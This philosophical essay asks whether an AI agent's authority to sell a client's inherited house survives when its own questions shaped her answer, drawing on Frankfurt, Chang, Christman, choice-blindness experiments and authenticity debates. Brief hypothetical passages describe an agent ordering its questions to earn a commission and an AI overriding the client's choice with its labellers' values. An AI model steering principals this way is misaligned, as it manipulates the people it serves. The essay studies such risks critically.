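Maya understood that the agent would act on her answer, so if authority comes from the act of instructing, the agent has her permission to sell. Chwang's argument is the strongest reason to doubt this, but it depends on holding the agent to a doctor's standard, and the legal rules for ordinary agents are less strict. The permission would be much less secure if the agent, or the company behind it, had chosen the opening question to get a sale. Director would say that the permission survives even then, but his position seems weaker there, because her answer could be challenged under either the conflict-of-interest rule or the doctrine of undue influence.

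Even if the agent had Maya's permission, it may not have treated her properly. A guest who angles for an invitation until he gets one isn't trespassing when he turns up, but his host may still have a complaint against him. Maya could complain that, on a matter this important, the agent took the first answer it got and instructed an estate agent the same afternoon. She would be accusing it of getting her permission carelessly, and the fact that she gave permission would be no defence.

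It also does not follow that Maya has made up her mind. People can give permission without deciding anything, as when a customer tells her hairdresser to do whatever he thinks best. If he cuts her hair short, she has no right to call it an assault, but it would be odd to say that she had decided on short hair.

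## Does an answer become the principal's own when she makes up her mind?

Supporters of a stricter endorsement view think Maya's "sell" carries full authority only if she has made up her mind to sell, not merely given permission. They don't require her to have decided before the agent asked, because answering questions is an ordinary way to form intentions. A husband may not have thought about Christmas until his wife asks what he wants to do. He considers it for a moment and says he'd like to stay at home this year. He now intends to stay at home, and nobody would call that his wife's intention because she raised the subject.

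The view needs some account of what making up one's mind adds to a sincere yes, and philosophers have given several.

### Wants about wants

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who both crave a drug and both take it. One hates his craving and wants his wish to stay clean to win. The other is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt explained the difference in terms of higher-order wants, which are wants about one's own wants. The happy addict has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him, while the unhappy one can truthfully say that something other than himself made him take the drug.

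On this account, it doesn't matter that Maya had no view when the agent asked. She wants to be free of the bills, and she may also want to keep the house in the family. If the first desire is the one she wants to act on, selling is her own choice.

Gary Watson raised the standard objection in 1975. A higher-order want is still only a want, so why should it represent where the person stands any more than the wants it is about? If Maya's wish to be free of the bills isn't her own until she approves of it, her approval would seem to need approving too, and so on without end. Watson proposed that a person's values represent where she stands, meaning her judgements about what is worth doing. That may work for an addict who thinks it better to stay clean, but Maya values both financial security and her family, and she hasn't judged which should come first here.

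Frankfurt had already suggested that a decisive commitment ends the series, and in 1987 he explained how by comparing it with arithmetic. Someone who checks a sum could always check it again, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a person's commitment to a desire is decisive when she makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. Frankfurt thought that deciding in this way makes the desire her own, even if it wasn't before.

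Frankfurt's test suits constructed answers well, but Maya could pass it because of a mistaken belief. If she says "sell" without reservation, she believes that thinking further wouldn't change her mind, but a single question about her family might have changed it. Frankfurt requires only the belief, so her commitment could be decisive even if the belief is false, just as a careless person can be sure of a sum she has got wrong.

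### Answering by deciding

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains why people can usually say what they intend without investigating themselves. If somebody asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky. Moran holds that people answer "what do you intend to do?" similarly, by considering what to do and deciding. If a woman learned that she intended to leave her job only by noticing how often she read job advertisements, she would be oddly estranged from her own plan. If Moran is right, it was normal for Maya to form her intention while answering.

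His claim fits best when the question is still open. Nishi Shah and David Velleman, writing about belief, distinguished asking whether one already believes something from asking whether to believe it. "What do you want to do with the house?" has the same ambiguity. Maya may hear it as a request to report a preference. Because the agent has just mentioned the upkeep, she would find that it worries her and report the worry as what she wants. She would be sincere but wouldn't have decided anything.

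Charles Taylor argued in the 1970s and 1980s that putting a want into words partly shapes it. Much of what people want is vague until they find a way to say it, and the words they choose affect what they then feel and do. Maya might say that she can't afford to keep the house, or that she is ready to let go of it. Either way she means to sell, but after saying the first she may go on hoping for a way to afford it. An agent that suggests the words therefore helps shape what she wants.

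Taylor thought some descriptions are truer to a person than others, and that people can deceive themselves. A defender of endorsement can therefore say that an answer fails if it distorts what the speaker cares about. This would rule out some answers, but probably neither of Maya's, since "sell" and "let" each express something she cares about.

### When neither option is better

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has developed an account of choices like Maya's. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers decisions where one option is better in some ways, the other is better in other ways, and neither seems at least as good overall. It is natural to say that such options are about equally good. Chang's *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that they aren't. Applied to the house, with "better" meaning better for Maya's life as a whole, it goes like this:

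1. Selling is neither better nor worse than letting.
2. Selling for an extra £2,000 is better than selling.
3. Selling for an extra £2,000 is still not better than letting.
4. If selling and letting were equally good, anything better than selling would also be better than letting.
5. So selling and letting are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

Chang uses a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie to answer the objection that one option really is better and Maya just can't tell which. A diner who has tasted both can judge that neither tastes better to her. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but she may still not prefer the improved pie to the sorbet. She isn't missing information, because what matters is how the desserts taste to her, and she is the authority on that.

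Some philosophers, including Raz, take the argument to show that the options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees, because people choose careers and places to live rationally, and she thinks rational choice requires a comparison. She concludes that, besides being better, worse or equal, an option can be *on a par* with another, which means that the difference between them has some size but doesn't favour either.

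| How the options compare | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

This typically happens when options have roughly the same overall value but are very different in kind, as with a secure career in law and an exciting one in philosophy. Others, such as John Broome, think it is indeterminate which option is better in these cases. Chang objects that people could then always settle the matter arbitrarily, which wouldn't explain why such choices are hard.

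It isn't clear that Maya's options are on a par. The diner has tasted both desserts, but Maya had no view because she hadn't thought about it. If she went through the figures and talked to her sister, she might conclude that letting was plainly better. Her two possible answers show that each option can look better when she has only some of the considerations in mind. They don't show that she would find neither option better after weighing them all.

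### Commitment and drifting

When options are on a par, the reasons that come from the world don't settle which one a person should choose. Chang thinks the person can then create a new reason by *committing*, which means putting herself behind some feature of an option. If Maya committed to financial security, she would have most reason to sell the house. If she committed to keeping it in the family, she would have most reason to let it. She wouldn't be making a mistake in either case.

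This gives the defender of endorsement a good answer to the complaint that Maya might just as easily have said "let". If the options are on a par, she could have gone either way, and her commitment settles the matter.

The idea that willing can create reasons is controversial. Chang compares it to stipulating what a word will mean, where the act of stipulating gives the word its meaning, but she says that nobody can will herself a reason to murder. A critic might say that a person who commits merely comes to care more about something she already cared about. Chang's view at least matches how people talk about marriage, where committing to someone seems to do more than recognize that he was the best candidate.

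A commitment in this sense is less binding than a promise. The principal can make it without anyone else accepting it, and it can lapse a moment later if she can no longer endorse it. Actions she takes because of it, such as marrying or instructing an estate agent, may be harder to undo.

People can also *drift*. A drifter intentionally chooses an option, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please her parents, but she doesn't put herself behind any feature of it. Chang doesn't regard drifters as irrational, since the option they take is no worse than the other.

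Maya's "sell" looks more like drifting. She answered only the question she was asked, and nothing in the example suggests that she took a stand on what the house would mean in her life. On Chang's account, the time to commit is after the other reasons have run out, and Maya had hardly begun to consider them. But people sometimes commit in an instant. She might have heard the word "upkeep" and realised that she was done worrying about money. She would have said "sell" in that case too, so the agent can't tell from her answer whether she committed or drifted.

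Drifting into a choice may be enough to create obligations as well as permission. A woman who drifted into law is still a lawyer and still answers to her clients, and Maya would still owe the buyer his keys if she had drifted into selling. But the agent would then have no ground for thinking that selling is what she has most reason to do, so it would have little reason not to wait a few days.

### Machines that stop and ask

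In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this to AI, proposing that engineers design machines to recognise hard choices. She argues that people face such choices all the time, so machines that share our values and choose on our behalf should face them too. She adds that it is never permissible to flip a coin in a hard choice merely because of how the options compare. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, quotes her as saying that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

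Chang thinks that even good predictions of what people would choose don't remove the need to ask them. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but that its values would still differ from that person's if the person never actually committed. If Maya's commitment creates her reason to sell, then until she commits there is no such reason for a prediction to be right about.

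Wang agrees that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, and gives a technical explanation. Engineers often have a system add up its objectives into a single score, so either one option wins or the options tie. They can instead have it list every option that no other option beats on all counts. But such a list can include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, and nobody finds that choice hard. A chatbot can say that a decision is difficult, but Wang regards this as playing the part of a decision-maker, because the model isn't weighing the options for itself.

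Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If all of them score selling higher, the agent treats selling as better, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. An extra £2,000 usually wouldn't make them agree, so the choice would stay hard, as in the small-improvement argument. He has not built this system.

He is less persuaded that machines should always stop and ask. A self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous. He also thinks it is fine to toss a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

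Neither objection has much force in Maya's case, because her decision is important and can wait. But Chang's proposal has another problem here, since the agent did ask. Once it has stopped, it still has to tell her what the choice is, and whatever it mentions first may determine her answer. If it would be wrong to decide what happens to the house by tossing a coin, it seems almost as bad to let the decision depend on which question the agent happened to ask first, particularly as Maya doesn't know that it did.

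Her answer would also be a poor guide to her values. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating, and that the record of the choice is the same in all three cases. An agent that recorded Maya's "sell" as proof that she cares more about money than family could be wrong about her for years.

### Defending choices that people didn't make

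Most accounts of endorsement rely on people being able to tell, more or less, what they have chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this by showing 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asking them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 pairs he secretly handed over the rejected one.

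Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they caught no more than 27%. Including the switches that participants later claimed in interviews to have noticed, the overall figure was at most 26%. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to speak up.

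Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the explanations participants gave for real choices and those they gave after missing a switch. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. A few gave reasons that fitted the face they had chosen, saying for instance that they liked her smile while looking at a solemn woman. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

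Few people have a stake in which stranger is prettier, so the later studies of moral and political opinions are more relevant to Maya. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers on moral questions. It found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and that people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

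Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, stopped people in two cities and asked how they would vote. The participants then rated 12 statements on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly stuck a sheet of altered answers over the originals, so that their answers overall favoured the other side. He asked each person to justify about four of the altered answers, and participants corrected 22% of the ones he asked about. He then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side.

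Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. It moved towards the altered result by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with less than two millimetres among 47 people whose answers the experimenter had left alone. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The paper's main figure, that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. About half of those whose vote didn't move said they had ignored the total because of their political identity or how they had voted before.

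### How long the new attitudes last

The researchers in the Swedish election study asked again about voting only within the same session, but other experiments have followed people for longer. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a version of the faces experiment in which participants later saw the same pairs again. They chose the face they had first chosen 93% of the time when the researchers had not switched the faces, but only 56% of the time when the researchers had.

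Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report two experiments on political opinions, the first with 140 people, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. The altered answers still influenced participants' views a week later, and the effect was larger for those who had also argued for them. In Simon and colleagues' job-offer experiments, the shifts had mostly faded after a week. One possible reason is that people who argue for a position give themselves reasons to keep it.

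Memories can shift too. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants answered a questionnaire, the researchers altered some of the answers, and the participants later answered a memory questionnaire. When participants had overlooked an alteration, their later answer moved towards it 68% of the time. They changed their answers to unaltered statements 19% of the time.

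Replications have had mixed results on whether the method changes people's voting plans. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used it in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". There is therefore better evidence that people often overlook the switch and defend the wrong answer than that the switch changes how they will vote.

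Given these experiments, sincere endorsement is weak evidence of what a person wanted beforehand. The participants meant what they said and often gave decent reasons for it, although minutes earlier they had chosen or said the opposite. So the agent shouldn't conclude that Maya has always been practical about property just because she explains fluently that she has.

### Endorsement without a prior want

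A defender of endorsement can reply that it isn't meant as evidence of a prior want. According to Frankfurt, Moran and Chang, making up one's mind gives a person an intention or a reason that she didn't have before. Her answer would then count even if it matched nothing she wanted earlier, just as a promise counts even if she made no such promise before.

This is a good reply as far as it goes, and it also gives the defender a principled reason to set aside the faces study. Those participants thought they were explaining a choice they had already made, so they weren't making up their minds about anything. Maya knew that nobody had yet decided about the house. Her answer would look more like theirs if the agent had wrongly told her that she had said she wanted to sell, and then asked her why.

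The Argentine results help the defender a little more. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Frankfurt's test requires commitment without reservation, and these participants seem to have had reservations they couldn't have explained. So an answer can be sincere without being decisive. But the raters in the faces study found no such difference in what people said, so an agent that relies on the principal's words might miss her reservations.

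The Swedish voters are harder to dismiss. At the end of the session, with the election weeks away, they answered an open question about what they were going to do, and some gave a new answer. By Moran's standard, those voters had decided. The defender probably has to accept that their new voting intentions were their own, and object to the experiment because the researchers deceived them. That isn't absurd, because a man who changes his politics after reading a false news story really does hold his new views.

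But deception can't be the complaint in Maya's case, since her agent told her nothing false. If making up her mind is enough, whatever the cause, then an agent that is good at getting people to make up their minds can obtain unlimited authority. The Swedish work suggests that an agent could do this by asking her to explain why selling makes sense. Frankfurt accepted that the causes of a person's commitments don't affect whether they are hers. Philosophers who put historical conditions on autonomy disagree.

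Maya's later testimony could not settle the matter either. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the reverse of choice blindness in *The right face at the wrong place*. People who got the outcome they wanted through the wrong movement rejected it very confidently, and their later preferences changed as a result. If Maya says next month that she never wanted to sell, she may be as sincere as she was when she said "sell", and as unreliable about what she wanted before.

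## Must an authoritative intention come from wants the principal already had?

One way to stop an agent from creating its own authority is to require that the principal's want be authentic. On a strict version, an intention must express a self that existed before the agent asked anything. People have something like this in mind when a careful friend puts her savings into a racehorse and they say it isn't like her. On a looser version, an intention may be entirely new as long as it came about in an acceptable way.

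Both versions make authenticity depend on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *snapshot properties* for features, such as weight or shape, that don't depend on how an object came to have them. Whether a banknote is genuine does depend on its origin. A forgery could match a real note fibre for fibre and still be worthless because the wrong people printed it. Frankfurt in effect treated a person's ownership of her wants as a snapshot property, while defenders of authenticity think it is more like being a genuine banknote.

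### Christman's two tests

John Christman, a philosopher, developed an influential account of what an acceptable history would be. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, grants at the start that nobody is self-made and that outside influences explain everyone's values. He wants to know which of those values are nevertheless the person's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his answer, which comes to this. A desire is a person's own if:

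1. she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose a doctor's son becomes a doctor. Under the first condition, the ambition is his own if he thinks about all the medical talk at the family dinner table and doesn't mind that it gave him the ambition, but not if he would have rebelled on learning that his parents were hiding letters music schools had sent him. The second condition deals with influences such as hypnosis, which might stop him from objecting. The third requires little more than avoiding obvious contradictions.

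The test doesn't ban any particular kind of influence. Christman argues that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who would autonomously want her choices formed that way. So if Maya were happy to let the agent's first question settle what happens to the house, as some people are happy to toss a coin, her answer could pass.

In 2009 Christman replaced resistance with alienation. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new conditions, which apply to the values and commitments that organise a person's life. Two of them require that she be competent to act effectively on the value and to reflect on it critically. The others concern how she would react if she thought at length, in various circumstances and without anything distorting her thinking, about how she came to have the value. It is authentic if she would not then feel alienated from it, judging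 that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life. Christman thinks that requiring people to embrace all their traits wholeheartedly would be too demanding, but that merely recognising the traits as theirs is not enough.

Quante objects that alienation is just as ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the kind that leaves a person without any settled sense of herself, almost everyone passes the test. If milder discomfort also counts, the test is about as demanding as the one it replaced. Quante also notes that the reflection can be hypothetical, with an onlooker working out how it would go. In Maya's case, the onlooker would be the agent whose question is in doubt.

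### Ann and Beth

A case Alfred Mele devised in 1995 shows why someone would want a historical test. Cyr presents Matt King's adaptation of it in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching, research and committee duties. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants Beth to work harder, and has psychologists find out what makes Ann so industrious. They find that it is her hierarchy of values. Neuroscientists then implant the same hierarchy in Beth and erase every value that competes with it. Beth is now as devoted to the profession as Ann, and when she reflects critically on her new way of life, she supports it just as fully.

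The case counts against the view that endorsement is enough, because every account of endorsement treats the two women alike. Beth wants her devotion to move her, so she passes Frankfurt's test. She judges the work worth doing, as Watson required, and she can put herself behind it, which Chang calls committing. If Ann's devotion is her own in a way that Beth's is not, the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Christman's 1991 test detects this difference, since the old Beth would surely have resisted if she had watched the neuroscientists at work. His 2009 test may miss it, because the new Beth no longer has the values that would make her object and might look back on the operation with gratitude. Christman would have to reply that erasing those values distorted her reflection.

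Philosophers usually ask whether Beth is morally responsible for what she does after the operation, but one can also ask what her agreement authorises. Suppose that on Monday the dean invites her to chair three more committees, and she accepts with pleasure. Her acceptance hardly seems to justify the dean in giving her the extra work. Yet if a student who knows nothing about the operation asks her to supervise a thesis and she agrees, the student seems entitled to rely on her agreement. So the implanting may affect what the dean can gain from Beth's wants more than it affects whether they are hers. This gives the sceptic some support, at least against an AI that behaved like the dean. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett 2015) takes a related approach, arguing that a social form of freedom explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and fanciful manipulation.

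### How defenders of endorsement reply

Frankfurt kept his position, adding only that a wholehearted desire must also fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). That would exclude an isolated implanted craving, but not Beth's new values. The neuroscientists removed everything that clashed with them, so her mind is probably better integrated than most people's. Christman observes that brainwashers can make a person's entire life coherent.

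Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view using Mele's example of a woman whom manipulators turn into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert thinks it is reasonable to blame her if she maliciously injures somebody. Blame is a response to ill will, and her ill will is real because she treats her desire as a good enough reason to hurt a person. Her victim can know what she thinks of him without knowing where she got her outlook. This is a fairly convincing argument that her victim may blame her, but it doesn't follow that the manipulators may hold her to agreements they made her want.

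A further reply draws on the debate about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and responsibly even if earlier causes determine everything they do. On their view, Beth's values can't be a problem merely because causes outside her control produced them, since the same may be true of Ann, whose parents and teachers presumably helped make her industrious. Some compatibilists therefore accept that Beth is responsible, a reply that Cyr calls "hard-line" and expects opponents to meet with disbelief. Others look for a difference between the two women. According to Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, many compatibilists say that manipulated people strike us as unfree because manipulation damages their psychological capacities. If that is the explanation, Maya has little to worry about, since a question about upkeep leaves her as able to think about the house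 as before.

Many historical theorists object to *bypassing*, which means changing a person's attitudes without engaging her capacity to assess them. The neuroscientists bypassed Beth's capacities completely, whereas the agent's question mostly engages Maya's, because upkeep is a real consideration and she thinks about it. But the order of the questions also affects her, and she doesn't assess that influence. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* allows that many everyday influences may bypass people in this way, and notes that opponents of bypassing needn't think it always removes responsibility. That view would be hard to defend, since people often shop while hungry and hunger can affect what they buy.

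### Where the first authentic want comes from

The strict version has a problem, because everyone forms their wants under some influence. Suppose a want is authentic only if it comes from a self that is already authentic. That self consists largely of earlier wants and values, which must have come from a still earlier authentic self. Tracing these back eventually leads to a small child whose wants came from her parents, neighbours and genes. So either nobody has authentic wants, or some wants are authentic without coming from an authentic self. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, suggests that without the influence of family, friends and culture we might have had no values at all. Christman reports that the philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar argument to conclude that free action is conceptually impossible.

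Robert Noggle, who devised the case of the crowded subway car, called this the paradox of self-creation in a 2005 essay. He answers, roughly, that a young child has no settled self for an influence to violate. Her upbringing gradually gives her a stable set of concerns, and these are hers because they make up the self she has, even though no earlier self chose them. Until she has that self, it makes no sense to ask whether a new want grew out of it or got in some other way. There need not be a first moment when the child has a self, just as French developed from Latin without any Latin-speaking mother raising a French-speaking child.

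Noggle seems right about how people come to have selves, but his answer makes the strict version less attractive. If Maya's mother could give her a love of family at five, and that love is now Maya's own, then a want isn't disqualified just because somebody else prompted it. A defender could still insist that wants acquired in adulthood must grow out of the self she has by then. But Maya's wish to sell arguably does, since she already cared about money, and so would a wish to let.

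The looser version can escape the regress if it only rules out a certain kind of bad history, without requiring a good one. Mele now takes this approach to moral responsibility. He illustrates it with Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, any of which she can shed. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, he thinks her values could still be hers even though she has no past in which she could have chosen them.

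The bad history Mele describes is extreme. Manipulators radically transform a person's values without her consent. Her old values were long-standing, she was responsible for them, and they ruled out even wanting to do the kind of thing she now does. Her new values leave her unable to choose otherwise, or any ability to do so depends entirely on values the manipulators gave her. Mele holds that a person with this history isn't responsible for the action. Maya's values never ruled out selling, and the agent didn't transform them. Mele doesn't claim that only this kind of history removes responsibility, but the sceptic can't use it to object to an innocent question about upkeep.

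### Whether anyone could test for authenticity

An AI that accepted only authentic answers would need some way to recognise them. Ahlin (2017) argues in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* that no reliable method exists. He discusses an invented ballet dancer, Anna, who has moved across the country and given up relationships for her career. She injures her leg and refuses a minor operation, risking an amputation that would end her dancing. She understands the situation, no illness explains her refusal, and nobody has pressured her. Her doctor thinks she isn't being herself. If patients' decisions had to be authentic, the doctor could set aside Anna's refusal and operate in the name of her true wishes.

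Ahlin sorts theories of authenticity into three categories.

| Category | What makes a desire authentic | What the doctor would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctionist | The person would endorse the desire if she knew why she had it | What Anna would endorse if she fully understood herself |
| Originist | The desire arose from a process she controlled | When and how her desire formed, and whether she was in control |
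| Coherentist | The desire fits her other desires or her life story | What else she wants, and which desires to discount if they clash |

A theory in any of Ahlin's categories could in principle make authenticity purely a matter of rational deliberation, but it need not. Ahlin counts Frankfurt as a sanctionist and Christman's 2009 view as coherentist, although it also has sanctionist features.

He then applies what he calls the argument from testability, which he takes from the bioethicists Sjöstrand and Juth. A theory is useful to a hospital only if it has consequences that a doctor can observe. Nobody can observe what Anna would endorse in a hypothetical state of mind, and Ahlin thinks checking whether she had reached such a state would take brain-scanning technology that doesn't exist. Tracing the origin of her desire would mean investigating her past, probably including interviews with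 people who knew her at the time, and she would have to consent to that too.

A different problem with coherence is that even a complete list of Anna's desires would not show which one to discard. Her devotion to ballet may have been the inauthentic part, and her refusal the first thing she has done for herself in years. Ahlin compares her to a woman who surprises everyone close to her by coming out as gay. The woman's attraction to women doesn't fit the desires she had shown before, but that is no reason to call it inauthentic. He concludes that in such cases the truth "cannot be *discovered*, but must be *decided*".

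His objections to the first two categories seem less decisive than his title suggests. Doctors can't observe a patient's competence directly either, but they assess it well enough to be useful. *Authenticity in Bioethics* (Ahlin Marceta 2019), his doctoral thesis, describes a standard interview for assessing competence that takes 15 to 20 minutes. An AI also has an advantage over Anna's doctor in tracing an intention's origin, because it was there when the intention formed and can keep a record of everything it asked. That record would show much more than a doctor usually knows, though not what Maya would have said to different questions or how far she controlled her side of the exchange. But more data wouldn't help with coherence, because somebody would still have to decide which of her wants count.

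Ahlin admits that his categories may not cover every theory, and he leaves out theories that judge a desire by its content. In the thesis he goes further and argues that judging another person's desires inauthentic is sometimes justified. Even in the earlier article, he allows that a surprising refusal might oblige a doctor to check the patient's competence again or explain the treatment differently. But he thinks the doctor shouldn't cancel her decision on the ground that it seems out of character. His argument also doesn't rule out authenticity, since a want could fail to be Maya's own without anybody being able to tell.

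### Observers find their own values in other people

People trying to pick out someone's real wants tend to favour the ones they approve of. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants about others' "true selves", the deepest and most authentic part of a person. In their first study, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in morally good behaviour than in bad. The second showed that this depended on the observer's own moral values, as liberals saw more of the true self in changes towards liberal values and conservatives in changes towards conservative ones.

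Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans, using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. Participants imagined somebody very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed, and judged whether the change reflected the person's true self. Both results held up. The effect size for the preference for good changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20, compared with 0.39 in the original. The effect of politics rose from 0.04, barely distinguishable from zero, to 0.35. Part of this rise may come from changes in method, since Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and no longer made everyone choose between "liberal" and "conservative".

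In other research, participants considered a Christian man who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Given the same facts about him, liberals were more likely to place his true self in the desire, and conservatives in the belief.

These studies concern moral and political matters. Most people don't regard selling a house as a moral question, but some do when it was their mother's. A person who thinks that families should keep such houses could easily think that "let" reflects the real Maya and attribute "sell" to grief or stress.

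An AI that screened answers for authenticity would need a standard. Its designers might write down what counts as acting out of character, or they might train it on examples that they pay people to label. If those people judge as the participants did, the AI will tend to classify whatever they approve of as authentic. Suppose they think it cold to sell a mother's house so soon. When Maya says "let", the agent starts looking for tenants. When she says "sell", it tells her that she may not be herself and suggests she sleep on it. This replaces her values with the designers', even though each message sounds considerate.

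This is an inference from experiments on people, and a careful designer might correct for some of the bias, perhaps by using a larger and more varied group of labellers. But Lee and Feldman also found that participants saw somewhat more of the true self in changes they thought fit social norms. The correlations were mostly weak, at 0.3 or below, but they suggest that a large group could replace one designer's values with conventional ones. Ahlin's objection to coherence would also remain, because Maya's other wants don't show what the corrected answer should be.

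### What authenticity requires of Maya's answer

If an authoritative intention must express a self that existed before the question, Maya can't give an authoritative answer. She had no view about selling or letting, and her older wants support both. A defender could require only that her answer be consistent with those wants, but both "sell" and "let" would meet that requirement, so it does nothing to answer the sceptic. The stricter requirement invalidates far too many intentions. Someone buying her first hiking boots could not authorise an agent to order a pair with deep lugs, even after the agent had explained what lugs were and she had decided she wanted them.

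Maya had one relevant want before the agent asked her anything, which was for it to deal with the house. If only earlier wants carry authority, the agent might have to act on that one and decide by itself whether to sell or let the house. She would then have less control over the house than if the agent had accepted her answer, even though the theory is meant to protect her from the agent's influence.

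If an acceptable history is enough, everything depends on how the agent asked. Suppose Maya finds out that chance determined which question came first. She might shrug, since the bills are real and she had to start thinking about the house somewhere. Her answer would then pass Christman's 1991 test. But she might also say that she would never have let her decision go that way if she had noticed what was happening, and then it fails. The 2009 test is easier to pass, because she could be annoyed about the order of the questions without wanting to disown her wish to sell. (Strictly, that test is about the values that organise her life, so applying it to a single decision stretches it.)

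Suppose instead that the company behind the agent had it ask about upkeep first to earn a commission. Maya would very likely have resisted if she had known. Her answer and frame of mind are the same as when the order of the questions is accidental, but her answer has a good chance of giving the agent authority only in the accidental case.

The agent could tell Maya how its first question may have affected her and see whether she objects, though the wording of that explanation might influence her again. Christman's 2009 test also depends on how she would feel after sustained reflection, which may differ from how she feels just after the agent tells her.

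## Must the answer hold up on reflection?

People often change their minds after sleeping on a decision. Maya has just lost her mother, and she agreed to a sale almost as soon as the subject came up, so she could easily regret her answer the next day. Supporters of reflective stability care more about whether her answer would hold up on reflection than about where it came from.

Their view is attractive partly because it can be applied without investigating Maya's past. But it needs an account of what counts as reflection, which philosophers have found surprisingly hard to give.

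### Picturing the facts

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) describes the process in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that could affect the desire, drawing on the accepted science of the day, facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic. Brandt called the process value-free because nobody is supposed to coax the person with praise, rewards or moral language.

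Suppose a man hoards tinned food because his family often went hungry when he was small. Each time he feels the urge to buy more, he pictures his full cupboards and the supermarket across the road. In Brandt's sense, the urge is irrational if it fades and rational if it persists however often he does this, even if his wife finds it silly.

Maya could do something similar. Whenever she felt inclined to sell, she would picture the repair bills, the rent she could charge, and her nephews running around the garden. If she still wanted to sell after doing this many times, her desire would have passed the test.

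### What a better-informed self would want

Brandt's proposal is a full-information account. According to Norlin (1995), such theories define a person's good as, roughly, whatever she would choose for herself if she fully grasped, both intellectually and imaginatively, her circumstances and the lives open to her. This better-informed self is sometimes called her Ideal Advisor.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the best judge of two pleasures is someone who knows both. Many others have since adopted it, including Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls, because what people actually want is often a poor guide to what would benefit them. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be miserable. He also points out that a person who has never tried pineapple and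 has no wish to can still benefit from eating it if she would love it.

Peter Railton usefully refines this view by appealing to what the informed self would want her *actual* self to want. An all-knowing Maya might enjoy being a landlord, since she would never pick a bad tenant. But she might advise the actual Maya, who hates paperwork and can't tell good tenants from bad ones, to sell.

These are theories of what is good for a person, and an Ideal Advisor is in some ways like Maya's sister with much better information. The sister's opinion couldn't authorise a sale, however wise she was. A defender of reflective stability therefore has to add that an instruction has authority only if the principal's informed self would stand by it. That is a strong claim, because people validly buy cars and book holidays that their informed selves would reject.

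### Three things an AI could aim at

The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought these ideas into the debate about AI in a 2020 article. It listed several things an AI could be aligned with, three of which matter most here.

| Target | What the AI does | Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Sell the house |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instruction | Sell it for a sensible price, without throwing out the family photographs |
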